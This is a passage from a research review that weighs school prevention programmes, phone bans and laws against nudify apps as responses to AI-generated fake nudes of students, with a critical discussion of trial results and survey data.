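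CrimeSolutions also found no significant effect after six months on students' knowledge, their attitudes, or their intentions to avoid violence or to step in as bystanders. The designers had expected these to change first and abuse to fall as a result. If abuse fell without these changes, supervision and sanctions probably did more than persuasion. This undermines the argument that fake nudes call for better teaching about consent and gender. But supervision is hard to extend to fake nudes because staff cannot patrol private chats, although a school could ask students which apps and group chats feel unsafe, as New York students did for their corridors.

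The restraining order applies more easily to fake nudes. A school with an order ready could separate victims from perpetrators as soon as it learned of the images. At Westfield High School, victims had to share classes with the perpetrators. The trial did not test the orders separately from the posters and patrols, so the effect of the orders alone is unknown.

### How many grades need the programme

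The lessons had looked better in the team's first experiment, which began in 2005 in seven middle schools near Cleveland. Taylor and Stein randomly assigned 123 classes to one of two five-lesson courses or to no lessons. Students who took the lessons knew more about harassment and reported less peer violence, but harassment did not change. They also reported committing more dating violence than the comparison group did. The researchers again suspected a change in reporting. This explanation is more plausible here because students were describing their own behaviour after lessons about it, but it is not reassuring that two trials in a row needed it.

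A third experiment, started in 2011, tested whether a school should give the programme to one grade or to several. Taylor, Mumford and colleagues (2015) report in *Assessing different levels and dosages of the Shifting Boundaries intervention* that schools were difficult to recruit and keep. The researchers had planned a comparison group without the programme but had to drop it, so all 23 New York schools received both parts. The experiment therefore can't show whether Shifting Boundaries works, only whether giving it to more students works better.

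After six months, students experienced harassment somewhat less often in the three schools that ran the programme in sixth and seventh grade than in the 11 that ran it only in sixth grade (0.20 SD). The nine schools that ran it in all three grades did no better than the sixth-grade-only schools. If covering more grades had caused the difference, covering three should have helped at least as much as covering two.

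The 12-month follow-up analysis included 814 students in 13 schools, down from 1,764 students. The researchers combined the schools that had treated two or three grades into one group and again found less frequent harassment there than in schools that had treated one grade (0.26 SD). But students in the combined group also reported committing more sexual violence against peers (0.23 SD). Repeating the programme with the same students a year later made no significant difference to any outcome.

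The researchers made dozens of comparisons, so the increase in sexual violence and the reduction in harassment may well both be due to chance. Readers could easily miss the increase, because the journal article, *The Effects of Different Saturation Levels of the Shifting Boundaries Intervention* (Taylor, Mumford and colleagues, 2017), covers only the first six months, and Stein and Taylor's summary leaves the increase out. The same team has led all three experiments with its own programme. Anti-bullying programmes had much smaller effects when outsiders tested them, so Shifting Boundaries needs an independent trial.

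### Dating Matters

Dating Matters is a much larger programme. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed it on the assumption that no single course of lessons would be enough. Students have lessons in grades 6, 7 and 8, and their parents can attend separate sessions. All school staff receive training, older teenagers promote the programme's messages, and local officials get help with policy and data.

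*Effects of Dating Matters® on Sexual Violence and Sexual Harassment Outcomes* (DeGue, Niolon and colleagues, 2020) analyses a cluster randomised trial in 46 middle schools in poor, high-crime areas of four US cities. From 2012 to 2016, 22 schools used Dating Matters and 24 used only Safe Dates, a ten-session course on dating violence for eighth grade. An earlier trial had found that Safe Dates reduced physical and sexual dating violence four years later. Dating Matters students also took Safe Dates in eighth grade, so the trial measures what the rest of the programme adds. The effect compared with no programme could be larger.

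The analysis covers 3,301 students in two cohorts, who started sixth grade a year apart. Over the three years of middle school, 47% said that someone had sexually harassed them and 29% that they had harassed someone else. Harassment included being shown unwanted sexual pictures and receiving unwanted sexual requests online. Forced sexual acts, which the researchers counted separately as sexual violence, were much rarer, with 6% of students reporting that they had been victims and 3% that they had been perpetrators.

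The next table shows how much lower average scores were in Dating Matters schools at the end of eighth grade. The percentages come from the averages that DeGue and colleagues published. Their method set two groups' averages equal unless the difference was statistically clear, so 0% means no clear difference.

| Reduction compared with Safe Dates alone | Girls, first cohort | Boys, first cohort | Girls, second cohort | Boys, second cohort |
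|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment victimisation | 24% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Harassment perpetration | 19% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Sexual violence victimisation | 26% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| Sexual violence perpetration | 30% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's text reports a 10% reduction in harassment perpetration for the first cohort, but its own averages imply a 19% reduction in that cohort and no reduction in the second. The 10% figure is the average of the two. The difference between the cohorts matters more than the average. DeGue and colleagues had expected the second cohort to benefit more, because the schools had a year's practice by then, and they have no clear explanation for why it didn't.

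The reduction in harassment victimisation is more convincing because it appeared in all four groups, but it was small. Scores across all the surveys were on average 0.8 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means frequent harassment of every kind. Typically at least 65% of the values were missing, partly because schools joined late or left early, and the researchers had to estimate them statistically.

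Even so, this is some of the best evidence that teaching about a specific kind of abuse helps. Safe Dates focuses on couples, while the Dating Matters lessons for sixth and seventh grade deal more directly with harassment by other students. DeGue and colleagues suggest this as one reason harassment fell further under Dating Matters. The parent sessions or staff training could also explain it, since the trial tested them together with the lessons.

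Effects on dating violence were similar in size. *A 10 year (2011-2021) systematic review of teen dating violence prevention programs* reports 8% less perpetration and 10% less victimisation than with Safe Dates alone. *High School Follow-Up of the Dating Matters® RCT* reports that students who took the programme in middle school were still at lower risk of dating violence in high school, though the results varied more between boys and girls and between cohorts.

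### Second Step, Coaching Boys into Men and Project Respect

A trial of the American programme Second Step tested more directly whether content about gender matters. The standard programme teaches empathy, communication and problem-solving, with some lessons on bullying. In *Randomized Trial of a Gender Enhanced Middle School Violence Prevention Program*, Espelage, Colbert and Little (2016) randomly assigned 28 Illinois middle schools to the standard programme or to a version with added material on gender and sexual orientation. Teachers in the second group also had two 45-minute training sessions on these subjects.

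Over one year, sixth-graders who had the added material bullied less than those who had the standard programme, and seventh-graders fought less. Both grades were more willing to intervene when others were mistreated. But Espelage and colleagues' conference summary lists no reduction in sexual harassment or dating violence, the outcomes that the gender material should have affected most. An earlier trial, in 36 middle schools in Illinois and Kansas, compared standard Second Step with no programme. After a year, students who had the programme were 42% less likely to report fighting, but sexual harassment had not clearly changed. After the second year, students reported less sexual violence in Illinois but not in Kansas.

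In Coaching Boys into Men, sports coaches talk with their athletes for about 15 minutes a week during the season about respect and about abuse of girls. Miller and colleagues tested it with about 2,000 athletes in 16 high schools around Sacramento, California. Abuse of dating partners had not clearly fallen after three months, but at the one-year follow-up athletes in the programme reported less of it than those in the comparison schools. DeGue and colleagues list it among a few promising programmes against sexual violence in adolescence. The programme is appealing for fake nudes because coaches have authority over groups of boys who talk to each other outside class. But the main results concern how boys treat girlfriends, and most boys who make fake nudes may never have dated the girls they target.

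In the UK, Project Respect combined lessons on dating violence with staff training, a review of school policies and hot-spot mapping like that used in New York. *Protocol for pilot cluster RCT of project respect* cites Safe Dates and Shifting Boundaries as the most promising earlier programmes. The pilot involved six English secondary schools, four with the programme and two without, enough to test whether schools can deliver it but far too few to show whether it works. According to *The Positive Choices trial*, the researchers concluded that schools should cover dating violence within broader relationships and sex education, not in a separate programme. A full trial of Positive Choices, a whole-school sexual health programme, now includes such lessons. The same reasoning would favour teaching about fake nudes within existing courses.

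### Do the effects extend beyond dating partners?

Most students who make a fake nude of a classmate are not in a relationship with her, so it matters whether programmes reduce abuse outside couples. *School-based interventions TO Prevent Dating and Relationship Violence and Gender-Based Violence* (Melendez-Torres, Orr and colleagues, 2024) is the most comprehensive review of this question. It includes 68 outcome evaluations of school programmes, from searches up to June 2021. It treats dating violence separately from gender-based violence, which includes sexual harassment, sexual assault and bullying over gender or sexuality, whether or not the people involved are dating.

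These are their results a year or more after the start of the trials. Odds ratios below 1 again mean less abuse.

| Outcome | All countries: odds ratio (95% interval) | High-income countries: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dating violence victimisation | 0.82 (0.68–0.99) | 0.77 (0.61–0.98) |
| Dating violence perpetration | 0.78 (0.64–0.94) | 0.71 (0.57–0.89) |
| Gender-based violence victimisation | 0.93 (0.80–1.08) | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
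| Gender-based violence perpetration | 0.90 (0.73–1.12) | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) |

Across all countries, programmes reduced dating violence but had no clear effect on gender-based violence. In high-income countries they seem to have reduced both, with a smaller effect on gender-based violence. The high-income finding is more relevant to American and British schools, but it comes from only five trials for each outcome, and the difference between richer and poorer countries could be due to chance. Melendez-Torres and colleagues rated the certainty of every overall result as low or very low, because the trials' results were inconsistent and, for several outcomes, there were signs of publication bias.

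If the odds ratio of 0.86 is right, programmes against sexual harassment work about as well as programmes against bullying. Its inverse, 1.16, is almost the same as the victimisation results for KiVa in the UK and Learning Together in England. If 50 students in a school of 1,000 were victims of fake nudes and this odds ratio applied to them, which nobody has tested, the programme would reduce the number to about 43. Since the measured effects of harassment programmes are no larger, the case for choosing one over an anti-bullying programme has to be that its content is more relevant.

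The category of gender-based violence closest to fake nudes is verbal and psychological abuse, which the reviewers took to include sexual harassment, stalking and cyber abuse. Only four trials measured long-term perpetration of this kind of abuse. Their combined odds ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.24, which is consistent with anything from a substantial reduction to a moderate increase.

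Melendez-Torres and colleagues suggest that programmes affect dating violence more than sexual harassment because dating violence usually happens in private between two people. A boy who learns that hitting or threatening a girlfriend is unacceptable can stop without anyone else changing. Harassment often happens in front of other students, who may laugh or treat it as normal, so the whole group's norms have to change. *Sexual Harassment in Early Adolescence*, a survey of English secondary schools, gives a similar explanation and favours changing the whole school's culture. It also found less harassment among students who felt more committed to school. But students answered the survey only once, so harassment may equally have made them less committed.

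This theory suggests that a clear message would work better against making fake nudes than against sharing them, because sharing depends more on how friends react. The theory is speculative because very few trials measured both dating violence and gender-based violence. The reviewers were comparing different programmes in different schools, and differences between the programmes or the schools could explain the gap.

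Sexual dating violence also seems harder to reduce than physical dating violence. *Efficacy of Interventions to Prevent Physical and Sexual Dating Violence Among Adolescents* (Piolanti and Foran, 2021) combined 18 trials with 22,781 participants. Programmes reduced physical and sexual violence when the two were measured together, but when they were measured separately, only the reduction in physical violence was statistically significant. CrimeSolutions rates dating violence programmes as effective at reducing perpetration of dating violence but ineffective at reducing sexual violence. The overall results for dating violence are therefore a poor guide to whether programmes would reduce fake nudes, which are sexual but involve no physical contact.

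Newer reviews are somewhat more positive. *Interventions to prevent violence against women and girls globally*, a 2025 review of reviews, concludes that the evidence for school programmes, including those on dating violence, is no longer conflicting. The Inter-American Development Bank's *What Works in School-Based Prevention of Violence Against Girls?* (2026) covers 71 studies and finds the largest effects, 0.32 SD, for programmes that try to change what students believe their peers approve of. But the bank warns that knowledge shifts more easily than behaviour, and its evidence includes changes in knowledge and attitudes, so schools should not expect abuse to fall by 0.32 SD.

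Melendez-Torres and colleagues also found that programmes on gender-based violence raised students' knowledge by 0.68 SD in the short term, but those that improved knowledge or attitudes did not always reduce violence. A school that teaches a lesson on fake nudes and then quizzes students will probably see better scores, but those scores would be weak evidence that anyone had stopped making or sharing images.

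### Simple or complex programmes

The evidence conflicts on how much a school needs to do. Melendez-Torres and colleagues conclude that a simple, well-delivered programme may reduce dating violence as much as a complex one. They think most successful programmes worked more by telling students plainly that violence was unacceptable than by making them feel they belonged at school. For gender-based violence, courses of lessons seemed to do better than other kinds of programme, but in New York lessons alone had no effect. The favourable result for lessons comes from very few trials, and the indirect comparisons between types of programme were inconsistent. A separate analysis in the review linked short-term falls in the perpetration of gender-based violence to changes in the school's social environment, which fits the New York result better.

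Programmes reduced dating violence perpetration more among boys, but gender-based violence perpetration more among girls. If boys make most fake nudes, as news reports suggest, the average effect on gender-based violence may overstate what a programme would achieve with the students most likely to make them.

*Strategies for reducing dating and relationship violence in schools* (Day and Golfen, 2025) summarises what young people told the reviewers about how schools teach these subjects. Many described the teaching as tokenistic and said that schools tended to react to events rather than plan ahead. School-wide assemblies took no account of survivors who might be in the audience, and lessons mostly ignored LGBTQ students. Some teachers were visibly uncomfortable, and students said that some made remarks about pupils' appearance. An assembly called in the week after a fake nude has spread could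 repeat most of these mistakes, with the victim sitting among people who have seen the image.

Several trials now measure harassment as a main outcome. *Stop Sexual Harassment* describes a trial in 38 Norwegian secondary schools, with students aged 13 to 15, that measures both victimisation and perpetration up to seven months later. In Scotland, researchers are testing Equally Safe at School, a whole-school programme against gender-based violence. Its primary outcome, according to the ISRCTN trial registry, is students' experience of sexual harassment after one year. *Evaluating a sexual violence primary prevention program in Australian secondary schools* (Haylett, Kuruppu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a smaller pilot. Neither the Norwegian nor the Scottish trial appears to have published results yet.

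## The case for keeping phones out of the school day

Supporters of phone restrictions point out that a phone supplies the camera, the app and the audience for a fake nude. Programmes on bullying and harassment have to change what students want to do or what their friends will tolerate, but a boy whose phone is locked away cannot pass an image around at lunch, whatever he thinks about consent. The rule is also simple to apply, because a teacher who sees a phone can take it without checking what was on the screen.

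By March 2026, 58% of countries had national policies banning phones in schools, up from 24% in 2023, according to UNESCO figures in Al Majalla's *Phones in schools*. Most of the debate is about attention and learning, but the British government gave online bullying as one of its reasons for backing all-day bans in English schools in 2023 (Euronews, 2023).

At least 40 American states have banned or restricted phones during the school day since 2023 (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*). The rules vary between schools, even within a state. In a Gallup survey from February 2026, 39% of students had a bell-to-bell ban and 48% could use their phones at lunch or between lessons (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of School Phone Bans*). In another sample, which included private schools, 56% had a bell-to-bell ban (Silver, Rapaport and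 Polikoff, 2026, *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans*).

### Which stages a ban could affect

A phone ban would do little to stop students from making these images, because they can typically save a classmate's pictures and make the fake at home. A ban does make it harder to photograph classmates at school, which may become more important if teenagers keep posting fewer pictures of themselves.

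A ban could do more to limit sharing. It should stop most students from showing an image to friends in the canteen, and it delays forwarding until the end of the day. A few hours' delay could be useful if someone reports the image in the morning, because staff could then find the maker before most of the school has a copy.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the sharing of fake nudes happens during school hours. A seven-hour school day, 180 days a year, takes up only about a fifth of a teenager's waking hours. *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (Abrahamsson, 2024) reports that teenagers in Norway use their phones most between 7 and 9 p.m. School hours could still account for more than a fifth of the harm, because the audience for a fake nude is usually at school and online abuse often involves students who know each other from school.

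Partial compliance is also a bigger problem for images than for distraction. If four in five students stop using their phones in class, distraction drops a lot. But one student with a hidden phone can show an image to a whole table, so the same fall in phone use might do much less to stop students showing each other images.

A strict ban could discourage reporting. A girl who reports an image she saw on a friend's phone at lunch may have to admit that one of them broke the rules. Schools could avoid this by promising not to punish phone use they learn about through a student's report of abuse.

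### Less bullying in Spain and Norway

The best evidence for bans comes from Europe. In *Banning mobile phones in schools* (2022), Beneito and Vicente-Chirivella studied two Spanish regions, Galicia and Castilla-La Mancha, that banned students from using phones in primary and secondary schools starting in 2015. They used difference-in-differences to compare the number of bullying cases that families reported to the police in each region with the number in 13 other regions between 2012 and 2017.

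| Region and age group | Reported cases per 10,000 students before the ban | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Galicia, 12–14 | 4.4 | About 15% fewer |
| Galicia, 15–17 | 4.5 | About 18% fewer |
| Castilla-La Mancha, 12–14 | 5.8 | About 18% fewer |
| Castilla-La Mancha, 15–17 | 3.9 | About 9.5% fewer |
| Both regions, under 12 | 0.3 | No clear change |

Few Spanish children under 12 had phones, so a ban should not have affected them much, and the last row shows no clear change in reported bullying in that age group. A general improvement in how the two regions handled bullying would probably have shown up among younger children too. However, they had so few reported cases that a change would have been hard to detect.

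The cases in this study were rare and probably severe. At 4.4 per 10,000, a school of 1,000 students would have about one case every two years. These cases may resemble fake nudes more than the everyday teasing that most surveys count, because families are more likely to go to the police about a sexual image than about name-calling. But the numbers depend on families' willingness to report, which could have changed for reasons unrelated to phones.

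Each estimate depends on a single region, so anything else that changed in Galicia in 2015 would look like an effect of the ban. Both regions also started with more reported cases among teenagers than the Spanish average, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. When Beneito and Vicente-Chirivella repeated the analysis on the 13 regions without a new ban, one region showed a significant fall in each age group. They call their results suggestive.

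It is also unclear how much the bans changed in classrooms. Both regions still allowed phones for learning, and in 2016–17 about a third of their secondary schools let students use mobile devices this way, close to the national average. At least one comparison region, Castilla y León, has banned phones in classrooms since 2007, according to La Voz de Lanzarote's *The ban on cell phones in schools reaches all of Spain*, although the study treats it as unregulated. This probably made little difference to the estimates, because the rule did not change during the study.

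Abrahamsson's study covers many more schools. In 2019 she asked all 1,187 Norwegian middle schools whether and when they had restricted smartphones, and 529 answered. She could match 431 of them to a yearly national survey that asks tenth-graders, aged about 15 or 16, how often other pupils at their school have bullied them. She followed each school's bullying score before and after it restricted smartphones.

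Two to four years after a phone ban, schools' average bullying scores were 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations (SD) lower. These estimates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p-values of 0.067 and 0.094). The separate results for girls and boys were somewhat stronger. Scores fell by 0.42 SD among girls after three years (p = 0.039) and by 0.39 SD among boys after four.

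Abrahamsson's effects can't be compared directly with those of the anti-bullying programmes because they are in school-level standard deviations (SDs), which measure how much school averages differ from one another. School averages vary much less than individual students do, so the same change looks larger in school-level SDs. Allcott and colleagues divide survey results like these by about three to convert them to the student-level SDs that most trials report. That makes the overall Norwegian effect roughly 0.08 to 0.12 SD, similar to or slightly larger than the effects of KiVa in the UK and Learning Together in England.

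Abrahamsson also describes the fall among girls as a 46% reduction from the average before the ban. She had rescaled the bullying scores to average zero across schools, so the percentage has no clear meaning and does not mean there were 46% fewer victims.

Schools' earlier levels of bullying did not predict when they introduced a ban, so recovery from an unusually bad year is a less likely explanation for the study's results. But Abrahamsson had no schools that never introduced a ban, so she compared schools that acted early with schools that acted later. Allcott and colleagues warn that the standard version of this method can give biased results when schools start at different times and the policy's effect varies. Abrahamsson published a later version of the paper in the *Journal of Human Resources* in March 2026.

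The most puzzling Norwegian result is that bullying fell by similar amounts under strict and lenient phone bans. About 45% of the schools with bans told students to leave their phones at home or hand them in before lessons. The others were more lenient, and many only required phones to be silent during lessons. If bans worked by keeping phones away at break time, when few adults are watching, the strict ones should have reduced bullying more. The comparison may be too imprecise to show a difference, or schools that introduced any phone rule may have been paying more attention to student behaviour in general.

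### The American study of lockable pouches

Allcott and colleagues studied a stricter measure, in which students put their phones in a pouch with a magnetic lock when they arrive at school and carry it until staff unlock it at the end of the day. Yondr, the main supplier, gave the researchers sales records showing when each school started using the pouches. The researchers compared schools that started between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years with similar schools that had not started by then.

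Schools that bought pouches were larger and more urban than others, and their students had lower test scores. The researchers adjusted for many of these differences and checked that outcomes in the two groups had been moving in parallel before the pouches were introduced. They also published their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results. The team released the paper in April 2026 and revised it in September, according to Barshay. The figures below are from the May version.

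The pouches reduced phone use. Teachers estimated that 61% of students had used phones for personal reasons in class before the pouches and 13% afterwards. Use also fell by 25 percentage points in the comparison schools, so the extra fall with pouches was about 23 points. Teachers recalled the earlier period from memory, and those who liked the pouches may have exaggerated the improvement. But location data from phones also showed about 30% less activity in school buildings by the third year. That figure includes adults' phones and some locked phones still switched on, so students' use probably fell by more.

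For bullying, the researchers used a student survey that asked how likely it was that someone from the respondent's school would bully them online. They scored the answers so that a higher number meant less expected bullying. On average, the score changed by −0.039 school-level SD after a school adopted pouches, with a standard error of 0.092. The estimate is therefore slightly in the wrong direction, but far too uncertain to count as evidence of harm. The 95% confidence interval works out as follows:

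- The margin of error is 1.96 × 0.092, or about 0.18.
- The interval runs from −0.039 − 0.18 to −0.039 + 0.18, or about −0.22 to +0.14 school-level SD.
- Dividing by three gives roughly −0.07 to +0.05 student-level SD.

The pouches are therefore unlikely to have reduced expected bullying by more than about 0.05 SD, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. They are also unlikely to have increased it by more than 0.07 SD. KiVa in the UK and Learning Together both reduced victimisation by about 0.08 SD, so the pouches probably did less on this measure than either programme. Dividing by three assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.1. If schools differ less than that in online bullying, the range in student-level terms is narrower.

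But this rules out much less than it seems to, because the outcome was measured by a single question about what students expect. A student may think online bullying is unlikely both before and after the pouches arrive, even if the number of victims has fallen. The schools that ran the survey were also a small, self-selected group. Fewer than 7% of the yearly school records for the period included any of the survey's main measures. The bullying analysis used 5,648 yearly records, while the discipline analysis used almost 154,000.

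Brian Jacob, one of the study's authors, was surprised by the result, according to the Ford School's *Lockable phone pouches in schools improve student well-being over time* (2026). Many teachers and students had told the team that phone use at school was behind much of the online bullying. Jacob suggests that the effects were weak in general because students may have moved from phones to laptops, which could also explain the result for online bullying. If a school locks away phones but leaves messaging sites open on its own laptops, students can still use the laptops to share an image.

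### Do all-day bans work better than classroom bans?

If most images spread during breaks, a ban covering the whole school day should work better than one limited to lessons. Vanluydt and colleagues (2026), in *Disconnect To Reconnect*, compared these two kinds of ban in the Netherlands, which introduced a national ban in secondary schools in January 2024 but let schools decide whether to apply it outside the classroom. They surveyed 1,398 students, with an average age of 16, in 15 schools with full bans and nine with classroom-only bans.

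The researchers asked separately about being bullied and bullying others, both at school and online. They found no significant difference on any of the four measures. For example, on a scale from 1 (never in the last few months) to 5 (a few times a week), online victimisation averaged 1.26 under full bans and 1.17 under classroom bans.

This is the only one of these studies to measure perpetration, which makes it particularly relevant to fake nudes. But it surveyed students only once, after the bans had begun, so it can't rule out that schools with more bullying chose stricter rules. With only 24 schools, it could also have missed a modest benefit. Every school in the analysis had some kind of ban, so the study can't show whether a classroom ban is better than none.

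England's SMART Schools study, by Goodyear and colleagues (2025), also compared schools with different phone rules. Vanluydt and colleagues report that it found no differences in mental health, physical activity, disruptive behaviour or problematic social media use, and that students made up for restrictions at school with more screen time afterwards. They mention no result on bullying from the study. They also cite two older studies in which online bullying was more common in schools that restricted phones, though those schools may have done so because they already had a problem.

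These results and the Norwegian comparison of strict and lenient rules give little support to the idea that extending a classroom ban to breaks reduces bullying. Extending the ban may still reduce bullying with images, because students need a phone to show a picture at lunch but can bully each other in other ways without one.

### Why the European and American results differ

The studies in Spain and Norway found less bullying after phone bans, while the American study found no change in how much online bullying students expected. The difference may be partly due to chance, since the Norwegian confidence intervals for all students include no effect and overlap with the American one. But the studies also used different questions, in different years.

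| Study | When the rules changed | Comparison | Bullying outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneito and Vicente-Chirivella, Spain | 2015 | Regions that mostly let schools decide | Cases families reported to the police |
| Abrahamsson, Norway | Mostly after 2010, with a peak in 2016 | Schools that introduced bans later | How often pupils at the school had bullied the student |
| Allcott and colleagues, US | 2022–23 to 2024–25 | Similar schools without pouches | How likely students thought online bullying was |
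| Vanluydt and colleagues, Netherlands | 2024 | Classroom-only bans | Bullying at school and online, as victim and perpetrator |

The most important difference between the studies is probably which outcomes they measured. The Spanish and Norwegian studies counted bullying of every kind, much of which happens face to face. A phone ban could reduce face-to-face bullying without changing what students do online in the evening, for instance if fewer arguments start over messages in class. The American study measured only online bullying, which students can continue at home. If this explains why the results differ, the American result is the better guide to fake nudes, even though its measure is weaker.

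Schools' earlier phone rules may also have affected the results. In the American teacher survey, about 62% of the schools that adopted pouches already required students to keep phones out of sight, and only 23% had no formal policy. Many schools were therefore replacing a loosely enforced ban with a stricter one. Some comparison schools also tightened their rules during the study, which would make the pouches look less effective than if they were compared with no restrictions.

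The American schools also had less time to show an effect. The analysis covered only the first year for those that started in 2024–25, while in Norway the overall fall in bullying was clearest after at least two years. Technology had also changed. When most Norwegian schools introduced their bans, only about 70% of teenagers there had their own computer, whereas a student who loses access to a phone now may still have a laptop in class.

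Most other American research on bans is about learning. Figlio and Özek compared schools with high and low prior phone use in a large Florida district that required phones to be silent and out of sight all day. Test scores rose by about 0.6 percentile points in the second year. A Harvard study of lockable pouches, released in November 2026, found that scores rose by 0.0087 standard deviations, which Barshay describes as "teeny-tiny". Thomas Kane, its lead author, argues that even this is good value for a pouch costing about $25. There is no bullying result in either Barshay's comparison or Allcott and colleagues' summary of the Florida study.

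None of these studies measured sexual images, real or fake, and none randomly assigned schools to a ban. Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025) ran a randomised trial of collecting phones in class, but in Indian higher education. Allcott and colleagues report that grades improved and well-being did not clearly change. A similar trial in secondary schools would be feasible, since many schools introduce phone pouches anyway and could draw lots to decide which start first. Researchers would need to ask students directly whether anyone had shown them a sexual image of a classmate, and whether this happened at school or elsewhere.

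### Suspensions and slipping enforcement

Bans have drawbacks for students, at least at first. In the year schools adopted pouches, suspensions rose by about 16%. Using California's figures, Allcott and colleagues calculate that this would raise the share of students suspended from about 3% to 3.5%, or five more students in a school of 1,000. The increase faded in later years. Students' well-being also fell by about 0.2 student-level SD in the first year, but by the third year it was 0.16 SD higher than it would have been without the pouches. The early fall and the later rise come from different groups of schools, so the students whose well-being fell may not have recovered.

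The extra suspensions could be punishments for breaking the new phone rule, or students without phones may have argued more in person. The disciplinary records combine all offences, so they don't show which explanation is right or whether any case involved a sexual image. Figlio and Özek found a similar short-term rise in disciplinary incidents in Florida, where schools didn't use pouches, which suggests that the rise has more to do with the new rule than with the pouches.

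Stricter rules may also damage students' trust in staff. In the Dutch study, students under full bans felt less connected to their teachers, scoring 3.61 on a five-point scale compared with 3.80 under classroom bans. The difference was only marginally significant after adjustment, and the schools may have differed in other ways. A loss of trust would matter because few victims of fake nudes already report the person responsible to the school, and even fewer may do so if a ban makes students see teachers mainly as people who confiscate phones.

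Enforcement also tends to slip. Silver and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of American teenagers in October 2025 and again in May 2026, and the share who ever used their phones during core classes rose from 28% to 42%. The share rose less under bell-to-bell bans, from 25% to 35%, than under looser rules, from 32% to more than 50%. The survey report includes no results on bullying.

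A ban could also move some phone use, and with it some image sharing, to after school, when no teacher is around to notice. In May, 30% of the teenagers said the rules made them use their phones more outside school, 12% said less, and 58% reported no effect.

Silver and colleagues nevertheless recommend bell-to-bell bans, because students used their phones less under them and disliked the rules less by the end of the year. These are reasonable grounds for using a ban to reduce distraction. At most, a school can reasonably expect a ban to reduce the showing and forwarding of fake nudes during the day, and only while staff enforce it. By May, 44% of teenagers said their teachers had become less strict about phones, but only 13% of the adults they lived with had noticed. A school that wants to know whether its ban still works should therefore ask students rather than rely on parents.

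## The case for punishment, law and action against the apps

Some people doubt that lessons or phone rules can do much about fake nudes. Teenagers were presumably no kinder in 2019 than in 2023, but few could make a convincing fake of a classmate until nudify apps made it cheap and easy. It seems simpler to take away the apps than to persuade millions of teenagers not to use them. These sceptics also think that a programme that cuts bullying by a sixth is a poor answer to an act that does harm the first time it happens. They want governments to ban nudify apps and force platforms to remove images, and they want students who make or share a fake to expect punishment.

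The argument about timing is persuasive, but the one about a sixth is only partly right. If a programme dissuaded one in six would-be makers, the number of victims would also fall by about a sixth on average, because each boy who stops spares everyone he would have targeted. But a single school could not rely on this. If two boys were each willing to make images without the other's help, and the programme had an independent one-in-six chance of dissuading each, the chance of stopping both would be 1/6 × 1/6, or about 3%.

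### What the law covers in December 2026

The main American law, the Take It Down Act, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or fake. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the Act's 48-hour removal rule since 19 May 2026. The rule covers messaging and image-sharing apps as well as social media, and platforms must also remove any identical copies they know of, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The civil penalty can reach $53,088 per violation.

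The Act has gaps that matter for schools. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that its criminal penalties apply to people who post images. They therefore do not cover a student who makes a fake and keeps it, although the law on child sexual abuse material may. The removal rule helps only if someone finds the image on a platform and reports it. It cannot remove copies saved on students' phones, and the Act does not ban the apps.

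Several states have made it a crime to create and share these images, according to *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026). In 2025 Illinois also told schools to cover deepfakes in their cyberbullying policies. Daniel Krause, principal of Willowbrook High School there, expects the new wording to prevent arguments about whether the rules apply to fakes. Laird and colleagues point out that Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, still requires American schools to address sexual harassment, so they can't leave a case entirely to the police.

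The UK has gone further by targeting the apps themselves. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a nudification tool, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The Act also lets courts order people convicted of intimate image abuse to delete the images. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the Act became law on 29 April and includes its own 48-hour removal rule, with personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages, according to *Crime and Policing Act*, a guide for police by the law firm DWF. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offences.

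The ministers' *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that Britain's separate offences of creating a fake nude, or asking someone else to create one, cover images of adults. For fakes of under-18s, prosecutors use the older law on indecent images of children. The government plans to make technology companies stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices, according to DCMS's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). If that protection also recognised fakes, it could block an image on the phones of students who receive it, which neither removal rule can do.

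The European Union's ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against producing such images, such as abuse detection. This wording matters because general-purpose AI systems can produce fake nudes too, and a ban limited to dedicated apps would miss them.

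### What schools do now

American schools already punish most of the students they catch, often severely. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked teachers who had heard of a student sharing a fake nude what happened to the student.

| What teachers said happened | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| School reported the student to the police | 38% | 24% |
| Long suspension (about three days or more) | 33% | 32% |
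| Expulsion | 21% | 15% |
| At least one of the above | 71% | 59% |
| Counselling | 29% | 39% |
| Restorative practice | 18% | 18% |
| No punishment | 3% | 0% |

The apparent fall in severe punishment may be due to chance, because only 37 teachers answered this question in 2025, giving the 59% a margin of error of about 16 points either way. But in both years most of these teachers reported at least one severe consequence, so schools do not seem generally lenient once they identify someone.

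Schools do much less for victims. In 2024, one in ten students said their school had provided resources to help victims get counselling, and equally few knew of help with removing images or going to the police. Laird and colleagues also found that only 36% of teachers thought their school had a fair process that adequately supported victims. Support has improved somewhat since then. The share of teachers whose school had provided resources for getting images removed was 5% in 2024. A year later it was at least 15%, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, and 27% of teachers reported some kind of resource for victims.

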